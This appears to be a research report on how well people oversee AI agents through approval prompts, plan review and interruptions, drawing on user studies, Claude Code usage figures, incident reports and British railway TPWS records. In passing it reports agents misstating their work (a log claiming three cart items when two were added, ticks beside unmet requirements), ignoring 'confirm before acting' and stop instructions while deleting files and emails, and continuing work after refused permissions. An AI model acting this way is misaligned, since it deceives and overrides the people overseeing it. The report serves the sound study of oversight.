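Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described the same gap in their own work. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted mostly of answers such as "yes" or "this did not work, fix this". Several deliberately checked less when a task mattered little, much as the value-of-checking rule predicts. But another said that the lapse could go unnoticed at the time when they were busy, and users can't weigh the value of a check they don't realize they are skipping.

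### Answers from a web agent

People make similar mistakes when they review ordinary web tasks, which require no programming knowledge. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once with a web agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer.

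In another task, the agent handling a participant's food order logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Even a careful reader could not have found the error without also checking the cart.

In the third study, twelve new participants did nothing but review. Each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and could search the web. They judged 73% correctly with the agent's usual step-by-step record and 77% correctly with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

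With the new display, participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, including those it had not met, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the increase.

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, especially in the second study. In the Lisbon booking, the agent's comparison of airlines and fares would look just as sensible if the flight were on the wrong day.

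Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same weakness when the work to review was much smaller. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

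### Reviewing a plan and then its execution

Some agents stop earlier and show the user a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. One group could edit the plan, a second could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

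All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one, so they evidently could not tell flawed plans from sound ones. He et al. think this was because the flawed plans looked plausible, with clear numbered steps that covered most of the request. One participant, who found planning difficult, mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

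When the agent carried out the flawed plan for the credit card task without help, it still got the right result 78% of the time. The researchers counted everyone who trusted that plan as wrong, which makes people's judgement look somewhat worse than it was.

The flaw in the currency task did much more damage. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Even participants who could correct the agent's actions failed, because they could no longer add a step at that point. Among those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got a correct result. The tutorial had covered the one-action limit, but most participants missed the problem or failed to fix it.

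Reviewing the execution helped most in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 22% to 23% of participants who could intervene during execution got a correct result, but that was well above the 3% to 6% among those who couldn't.

Participants also damaged plans that needed no changes. In a task about setting alarms, the agent's plan was sound, and 89% to 95% of people who couldn't edit it got a correct result, compared with 75% to 82% of those who could. Review improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Averaged over all six tasks, letting people edit plans had no significant effect, and the four groups got correct results between 47% and 56% of the time.

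These participants were also active, with 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changing at least one. But the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. With a better agent, fewer plans would need repair and edits would more often risk spoiling a sound one, so the benefit of letting people edit every plan could shrink. Participants also earned only a few pence for each good plan or correct result. People may check plans more carefully when the work is their own, as Claude Code users' readiness to reject plans suggests.

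Making people think about a plan before they judge it has had unclear results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who were given AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans each contained one plausible error, such as a missing step. Some participants first had to identify an assumption behind a step, and others had to answer a what-if question about a key step changing or failing. Those who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with the what-if group, not with people who were asked no question. A regression also linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback, so the experiment doesn't establish that it helps. Participants found the what-if question more helpful,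 although those who answered it accepted flawed work most often.

### What makes people look harder

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a failed check got participants' attention because it showed that something was wrong and they couldn't hand off the code until it passed. The researchers also wanted to know whether a visible failure would make people more careful with the next piece of work. One of their interviewees had said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

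Participants fixed silent defects about equally often whether the defects came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks (39%) or after it (40%). But among the defects that came after it, the order of the tasks may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This could mean that a failure makes people careful only until the next success. But the first group had only 12 people and the second had six. The published counts also don't quite agree, since the overall 40% implies 14 fixed defects and the two groups contain 13. One more success among the six people would have doubled their rate.

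Another reason to doubt that the extra care simply wore off is that the six people fell below the rate seen before a failure, which would have given about four of 11 rather than one. They may have been unusually poor at finding defects, or a correct result straight after a failure may have reassured them too much. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

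Showing participants what they had missed may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised far more of the defects. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after learning that one had failed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Outside an experiment, users seldom get such prompt and complete feedback on what they have missed.

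The time participants spent on each task is harder to interpret. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code after they found the defect. The participants who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking.

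In the web-agent study, where nobody had to repair anything, the difference in time largely disappeared. With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer and 234 seconds to accept one. A guideline of five minutes per answer may have evened out the times. Longer review also doesn't help much if people check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants took an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, and only one of 12 fixed the defect. The billing task took an average of 6.1 minutes, and nine of 12 fixed the defect.

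Skill in the subject seems to help people choose what to examine. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants were beginners and seven advanced, and they rated their own skill. The less experienced participants fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident, so they had no obvious reason to ask for help.

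Experience with AI tools, by contrast, had no association with fixing defects in the programming experiment. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct. A beginner who uses coding agents every day may know how to ask for a billing program but not think to test it with a refund.

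## What usage records, interviews and incident reports show about deployed agents

Companies that run agents have records of far more people than experiments do, and those people are working on their own files. But a record of a click doesn't show whether the click was right. Researchers can tell when they plant a flaw in an agent's work themselves, because they know the right answer.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

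Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post. The approval rate was 93% in an earlier company post. Anthropic thinks such high rates suggest that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't infer careless review from a high approval rate alone. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are for bad actions. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad actions. If only ten of the 1,000 were bad, the perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than real users do. To tell the two reviewers apart, we would need to know which actions they should have refused, as the vendor did in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

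The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Rejections fell by more than half, perhaps because users became less careful, because the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or because the people who refused most often had moved to another mode.

The contrast with plans does show that users don't approve everything put in front of them. This may be partly because a plan shapes a lot of later work, which makes it more worth reading. Plans also concern the decisions users tend to keep for themselves, while permission prompts mostly concern how to do the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

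Even so, the 39% doesn't measure how many flawed plans people catch, since a user may reject a sound plan because she wants a different one. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as sound ones.

### Stops that users have removed

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, without permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% may include people who silenced the prompts for a single harmless command as well as people who have no permission prompts left.

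As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python", for example, allows Python programs that delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic therefore regards such rules as essentially the same as allowing every shell command. It reports that 43% have such a rule and another 5% allow every shell command outright, apparently as shares of all active command-line users.

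Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions that bypass prompts involve little risk, such as work on a disposable copy of a project. Better prompts can't help in sessions that don't show them, whatever the risk. If people caught half of the bad actions they were asked about, bad actions were equally common in every session, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, people would catch only 37.5% of bad actions overall.

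The 97% approval rate also depends on which prompts users have turned off. People in bypass mode contribute no prompts to it, and they may be the ones who would have approved everything. Among other users, those who have silenced routine prompts answer a riskier mix of prompts than those who have not. The rate therefore covers only the prompts that remain and does not measure how carefully Claude Code users as a whole would review an agent's actions.

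### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

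Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many other sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 30 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 30. If they flagged 476 manual sessions and 1,250 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were overall, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

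Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks, skills or safeguards from those who kept manual approval. The comparison averages over careful and careless reviewers, but Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

The comparison suggests that serious harm can occur when manual approval is switched on. But we can't count each case as a failed review, because Anthropic does not say whether the harmful action triggered an approval prompt. Many users have written rules that let commands through, so some of the actions may have run without a prompt.

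### Experienced users approve more in advance and interrupt more

Users can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

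Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to supervise the agent more effectively as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Records from Anthropic's own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, rather than because they were paying less attention.

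But interruptions could also rise without anyone paying more attention. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, but once she turns the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupted only in sessions with full auto-approval and that all sessions had the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 25% of the turns in those sessions (5% ÷ 20%), and experienced users at most 22.5% (9% ÷ 40%). Experienced users would be watching no more closely than new ones, and total supervision would have fallen because they would be answering prompts in a smaller share of sessions.

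The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

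The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so reaching 750 sessions required an average of nearly five a day. These people may have preferred to work this way from the beginning, in which case the figures partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in individual users over time.

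Anthropic acknowledges two further explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at that time steered new users towards approving each action. The published rates don't show whether people interrupt when the agent is going wrong, or how often they let it go wrong undisturbed, so we can't tell whether experienced users supervise agents better or just less.

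People also appear to supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a person.

### When the agent stops itself

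Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to get test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to obtain a password or other access. Most of these stops require more than a yes or no from the user. Someone who has lost track of the task can still click "Allow", but to run a test for the agent she has to find out which test it needs. This makes it harder to let the agent continue without review, though she can still pick one of two approaches without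 understanding either.

### Who steps in on ordinary web tasks

Most of these records come from software work, but Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people aged 20 to 30 using an agent on everyday websites. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami on a $2,000 budget, and ten of their own choice. The agent highlighted its next action in the browser, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. The researchers call the collection of 400 tasks CowCorpus.

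On the set tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper elsewhere reports 1,476, so it is unclear how much people intervened.

Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they acted and whether they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups.

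| Style | When the person steps in | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tends to keep control, often to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late and for many steps | The person and the agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person hands control back |

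The researchers set the number of groups at four, with an average of five people in each, so the styles are better treated as descriptions than as established types. The actions alone also can't show how closely a hands-off user was watching.

People gave several reasons for stepping in. Some corrected mistakes, such as a filter the agent had chosen before it finished a search, or intervened when the agent kept repeating an action. Others took over because the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA, or because they wanted to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

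People also stepped in when the agent's choices didn't match their preferences, including ones they hadn't stated. A participant might ask for toothpaste and mention the brand only after seeing the agent choose another. The woman with the Lisbon booking might not realise that she minds a 6 a.m. departure until she sees one. An agent told to stop when an instruction is unclear may miss such cases, because the request looks complete when the user makes it.

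### Agents that predict when people will step in

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person was about to intervene. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4% over the same models before training, which did very badly. After training, the better model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps, the same score as a rule that always predicted no intervention.

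The trained model correctly predicted some interventions, which that rule could never do. The published rates imply that it predicted 16 interventions, eight of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. An agent that stopped at every step would have caught all 37 but also stopped unnecessarily 214 times.

The researchers also tried an agent that asked users to step in only when a model predicted they would want to. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new people tested it. Across six questions, their average ratings were 36.8% better than those the original participants had given the earlier version. Their average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent was 5.25 out of seven, up from 4.05.

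The comparison was not randomised. The new participants had never used the earlier version, and the four who came back may have been among those who liked it most. The study also measured satisfaction rather than how many of the agent's mistakes people caught. An agent that asks less often may well be more pleasant to use, even if people catch fewer of its mistakes.

CowCorpus can't show much about ignored stops either. The researchers paid participants for each task and let them make up to three attempts and choose which one to submit. Someone who walked away during one attempt could have submitted another.

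### What practitioners say about their own reviews

The Claude Code records and CowCorpus can't show whether someone read a request before approving it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners directly in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107 people, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. They could choose more than one answer. On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so the level of care people report depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

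A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This is roughly what the value-of-checking rule predicts, as long as people can recognise the risky requests. Careful checking also depends on having time. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and that they would test the result and ship it if it worked.

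Many practitioners also supervise agents outside the prompts. About 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52% check the result afterwards and 50% set limits beforehand, while 40% let it run with little monitoring. Someone who clicks through prompts may therefore still review the finished work. That review would leave most silent defects unfixed if it resembled those in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed only 39% of them. It would also happen too late to prevent harm such as a password leak.

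Even someone who carefully refuses an agent's request may not know what the refusal achieved. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A log would still record these as informed refusals.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants in future, because users may approve requests out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. The same caution applies to the removed stops in Anthropic's figures, since someone who clicks "don't ask again" late at night may want that permission to last for months or may only want to finish the task.

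The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. Participants also can't report dangers they failed to notice, and a reviewer who reads every prompt but misjudges the dangerous ones could honestly describe herself as careful. Nearly three-quarters of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none.

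### Stops that nobody answers

We know least about how often an agent stops and nobody responds. Anthropic's published approval (97%) and rejection (3%) rates add up to 100%, leaving no share for unanswered prompts. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it stopped, but not how long it then waited. To measure ignored stops, a company could publish how long users took to act after each stop, and the share of stops after which they never did.

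The closest figures are for coding sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Anthropic found that users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. It counted a session as abandoned if a model judged it a failure and it produced no code. Only 4% of the novices' troubled sessions ended in a success the researchers could verify, compared with 15% of the experts'.

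Novices therefore seem to find it harder to get an agent working again when it runs into problems. But the figures don't separate people who never returned from people who read the error and made an informed decision to stop. Others may have finished the work by hand or started a new session.

Finished code can also wait for a person, as a pull request. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues, who found that pull requests with an AI co-author received fewer recorded comments and reviews than those by people alone, and people merged them faster. This looks more like work continuing unreviewed than a stop being ignored, because someone did respond by merging the code.

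Both explanations may be wrong. A developer working with the agent may have read the code in her editor before opening the pull request, which the record would not show. AI-assisted changes may also be smaller or more routine. A better record would follow each task through every human stage and count how often someone approved the plan, opened the changed files, edited them and merged the result. If people approved many plans but few of the resulting changes reached a pull request, we would know where people dropped out, but not whether they had forgotten the work or rejected it.

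Eight of the 115 practitioners surveyed said they had not noticed an agent asking for permission, though all of them used agents. They may have used settings that remove the prompts, or answered the prompts without recognizing them as requests for permission.

### Reports of damaged files

Incident reports start with harm that has already happened and trace it back to what the person did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without any demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

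Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information about what the action would do. A few reports involved both. These are contributing causes, not judgments about who was to blame. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, and many reports had more than one cause.

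In some of these cases, reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped. An agent might ask to run a program called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A user who notices the stop and reads the whole prompt still lacks the information she needs, because it is in the file.

Other reports show how a stop turned off for one task can stay off after the task is done. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. This may have been reasonable for that job, but the protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

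Users had allowed actions without approval in about 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. These figures can't show whether bypassing permissions adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products and include many cases without actual harm, and people who report damage may not mention their settings. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many sessions required approval, how many didn't, and how many of each caused damage.

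Incident reports leave out most successful handoffs, because a user who reads a prompt and refuses a deletion has no damage to report. The reports could look the same even if people prevented a hundred deletions for every one that went through.

Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that revealed when they became aware of it. The true share is probably lower, because people seldom report harm they haven't noticed, and the cases in which the user never found out came from security researchers. The agents often gave no warning, continuing as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known.

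In 56 of the reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the software had cut the instruction from the text available to the model while shortening a long session. Yan recounts a similar incident with an open-source agent. A safety researcher told the agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

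Yan's account is second-hand and does not explain why the instruction failed, and one incident can't show how common such failures are. But the researcher noticed the problem and tried to intervene, as the handoff assumption predicts. She had relied on an instruction that the model could fail to follow. A permission check in the surrounding software would have blocked each deletion until she answered.

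## What railways, hospitals, roads and cockpits record

A permission check outside the model would have protected the researcher's inbox only if she had answered each request sensibly. Since the early 2000s, Britain's railways have had a comparable system that applies a train's brakes whatever the driver is doing. The rail industry has counted how often drivers then set off again without permission.

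### A stop the driver can clear

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by the industry body that oversees the system, describes how it works:

1. While a signal is red, a pair of transmitters in the track beside it stays switched on.
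2. A train that passes over them brakes automatically, whatever its speed. At many signals, a second pair further back brakes trains that approach too fast.
3. A light flashes in the cab, and the driver presses a button to acknowledge it.
4. One minute after the braking began, the brakes release and the driver can move off.

The rule book requires the driver to call the signaller immediately after such a stop. The signaller, unlike the driver, can see which routes are set for other trains. But once the driver has pressed the button, the brakes release whether or not he has called. In a "reset and continue", the driver clears the intervention and drives on without the signaller's authority.

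If a train driver does nothing after a stop, the train stays where it is, so the main effect is delay. The greater danger is that the driver sets off again without finding out why the train stopped.

Train drivers sometimes have a legitimate reason to override the automatic stop. If a signaller authorises a train to pass a red signal, the driver first presses an override button. The override ends when the train passes the signal, or after 20 seconds on a passenger train and 60 on a freight train, and pressing the button again does not extend it. When a Cursor user turned off deletion protection for one job, no such time limit turned it back on, and the user later lost most of a project. A driver can also switch off the whole system if it is faulty, but on lines fitted with TPWS the train may then go no faster than 40 mph until a second competent person joins the driver.

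### One driver at Purley

*Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey, 18 August 2006* (2007), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a "reset and continue" incident south of London. The driver of a freight train had 36 years' experience and had never passed a red signal before. He backed his train out of a yard into the station and stopped 12.9 metres short of his signal, which hung from a gantry. He would have needed to stop about 25 metres back to see whether it was green. He saw a green signal at eye level, meant for the next platform, and set off.

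TPWS stopped the freight driver 35 metres past a red signal. A passenger train was leaving the next platform on a conflicting route, and its driver noticed the danger and braked from about 12 mph. The freight driver didn't see the other train. He took out the key that activates the cab controls and put it back in, which clears the brakes in about 30 seconds instead of the full minute. Then he drove on without calling the signaller, over points set against him.

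The signaller saw on his panel that the train was still moving. He had no direct radio link to the freight cab, so he turned the next signal red. The driver stopped there, about 1.5 kilometres past the first signal, and learned of his mistake when he spoke to the signaller by phone. The incident caused minor damage to the points and no injuries.

The driver knew that TPWS had stopped the train but did not realise the stop was justified. He had experienced two activations at Purley that he considered false, and RAIB could not establish why they had happened. He had also pressed the override button before backing into the station, and RAIB thought this had probably confused him about the later stop. The override had expired about a minute before he passed the red signal. If it had still been active, TPWS would not have stopped the train.

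RAIB's explanation is partly an inference. RAIB states in one part of the report that the driver believed the intervention was false, but in its analysis calls this likely, because he could not explain why he had driven on. The data recorder shows what he did with the controls, but not what he was thinking. RAIB also could not determine how much fatigue had contributed. A thunderstorm had woken the driver at one in the morning, and he had slept very little before his alarm went off at 3:45.

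Two other drivers had passed the same signal at red after mistaking the neighbouring signal for their own. In January 1999, before the railway installed TPWS there, a driver went about 1.5 kilometres past the signal. In November 2002, TPWS stopped another driver after 18 metres, and he did not reset it and continue. TPWS stopped the 2006 driver after 35 metres, but he reset it and went as far past the signal as the 1999 driver had. Three cases can't establish how much protection TPWS gives, but they show that a reset can completely undo it.

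### The same label for different mistakes

The Purley driver's employer had two other cases of reset and continue in 2006. At Newport, a driver misread a signal, and TPWS stopped his train. He did not see the flashing light on the panel and apparently never considered that TPWS might have applied the brakes. At Reading, a driver who did not know the route well realised he had passed a red signal. He reset TPWS and drove on because he believed he had to move his train somewhere safer.

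The Newport driver noticed that his train had stopped but not what had stopped it. The Purley driver knew what had stopped his train but misjudged whether the stop was justified. The Reading driver understood that he had passed a red signal, then made a bad decision about what to do next. A clearer warning might have helped the first two drivers. It could have helped the Reading driver only if it also told him to stay put and call the signaller, because he already knew he had passed the signal.

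Training was another weakness. The employer's 1999 video about TPWS did not mention that drivers must contact the signaller after an intervention. The local manager who assessed the Purley driver had received no TPWS training.

When a train operating company first ran simulator scenarios involving the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), some drivers did not realise that TPWS had applied the brakes, and others switched it off or pressed the override button. Drivers who made the required call to the signaller could still misunderstand the situation and make mistakes. When the signaller asked whether they had isolated the system, drivers often answered "No, I'll go and do it now", even when this was the wrong thing to do. The Train Protection Strategy Group gives no error rates for these sessions.

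### How often drivers drive on

RAIB counted 22 cases of reset and continue between July 2001 and its report in August 2007, 18 of them on passenger trains. Four of the latest 50 TPWS interventions at signals (8%) ended this way, but one case more or less would change that share by two percentage points.

The Strategy Group's count is larger and more reliable. By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that passed a red signal without the driver braking. In 41 of these cases (4.4%), the driver reset the system and continued. Accident investigators would have little reason to write about most of the other 888, so the investigated cases alone would make drivers' responses look much worse.

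Some of those 888 may not have been informed takeovers. A driver may call the signaller because the rule requires it, and learn only from the call why his train has stopped. But the rule doesn't depend on him diagnosing the problem correctly himself, which is an advantage over an approval prompt that leaves everything to the person reading it.

Drivers also seem to have become less likely to reset and continue. Of the 41 cases, the industry had recorded 30 by the end of 2008, and only 11 came in the next six years. TPWS stopped trains at red signals about 0.20 times a day on average between 2005 and 2014. At that rate, there would have been about 438 interventions from 2009 to 2014 and 491 before then, so the share of drivers who continued would have fallen from about 6% to 2.5%. These are estimates because the number of interventions varied over the decade, and the higher number in the last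 two years would make the recent share slightly lower.

The counts could also omit unreported cases. RAIB cites an estimate that TPWS applied the brakes about three times as often as drivers correctly reported. The missing reports were for brake applications at speed restrictions and the ends of platform tracks. Drivers disliked the paperwork, and some feared disciplinary action. After one operator began checking its trains' data recorders every day, unreported brake applications fell almost to zero. Cases at red signals are probably harder to miss, because the signaller can see a train enter a section of track it should not be in.

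### Why a driver might distrust a good system

TPWS rarely fails to act at a red signal. Between January 2002 and April 2013, it should have applied the brakes in 1,770 overruns on equipped trains, and it failed to work properly in five. In two of those five, the system was already out of action on the train. An alarm this dependable in real emergencies can still give people reasons to doubt it at other times.

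TPWS stopped trains that had passed a red signal about 0.20 times a day, or 73 times a year, across the whole network, so most drivers would very rarely experience such a stop. They more often encountered TPWS when approaching a speed restriction or the buffers at the end of a track, where it applied the brakes if they were going slightly too fast. Many were sure they could have slowed down in time, and records often showed they had exceeded the trigger speed by only one or two miles an hour.

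Drivers thought these brake applications were unnecessary, although the system was working as designed. Like the guard whose security system kept showing him trees moving in the wind, they were learning from ordinary cases what the next alarm was likely to mean. The same flashing light later appeared after a red signal.

The industry tried to prevent some needless stops. Network Rail, which runs the track, applied to remove about 40% of the TPWS equipment at speed restrictions, and began to adjust the trigger speed at buffers so that a train could approach at an indicated 10 mph without triggering the brakes. In 2005, the industry also changed the reporting rules to reduce disruption after minor interventions.

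The apparent fall in reset and continue fits the value-of-checking rule, which predicts that people take a stop more seriously when fewer stops are false or trivial. It also fits the view that attention is a limited supply. But operators were improving training and monitoring over the same period, so the figures don't show which change helped. They also don't distinguish between the two theories, because the railway removed stops that drivers considered pointless rather than a random selection.

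### Telling the driver what happened

The original cab panel used the same brake light for passing a red signal, going too fast, and failing to acknowledge a separate warning in time. There was no sound when TPWS applied the brakes. On some trains, including those at Newport and Purley, the panel was also outside the driver's main field of view.

RAIB recommended that the panel show when a red signal had caused a stop, and that drivers no longer be able to clear such a stop with the key. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, was already trying to develop panels that would help drivers work out why the brakes had come on. Its project, *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*, ran from 2007 to 2009.

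The result was a panel with separate indicators for the three events. According to Rail Engineer, a driver who passes a red signal (a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD) hears an alert tone and the message "SPAD alert, contact signaller", which continues until he presses the indicator. Under the new design, drivers also can't release the brakes by switching the controls off and on.

The message covers more of the handoff than the old light did, since it gets the driver's attention and tells him what happened and what to do. It would probably have helped the driver at Newport. At Purley, it would have contradicted the driver's belief that his signal was green, though someone convinced that the system was faulty might still have dismissed it. All three drivers would have heard the instruction to call the signaller.

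The brakes still don't depend on that call. A designer could require the signaller to release them, which would prevent a driver from continuing alone. That requirement could also strand a train if the signaller couldn't communicate with it, and at Purley the signaller had no direct radio link to the cab.

Industry standards require the three-indicator panel on new trains, but operators could choose whether to fit it to existing ones. An industry working group had concluded that converting existing trains was not reasonably practicable, given the cost and the remaining risk. The new panel is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in reset and continue by 2014.

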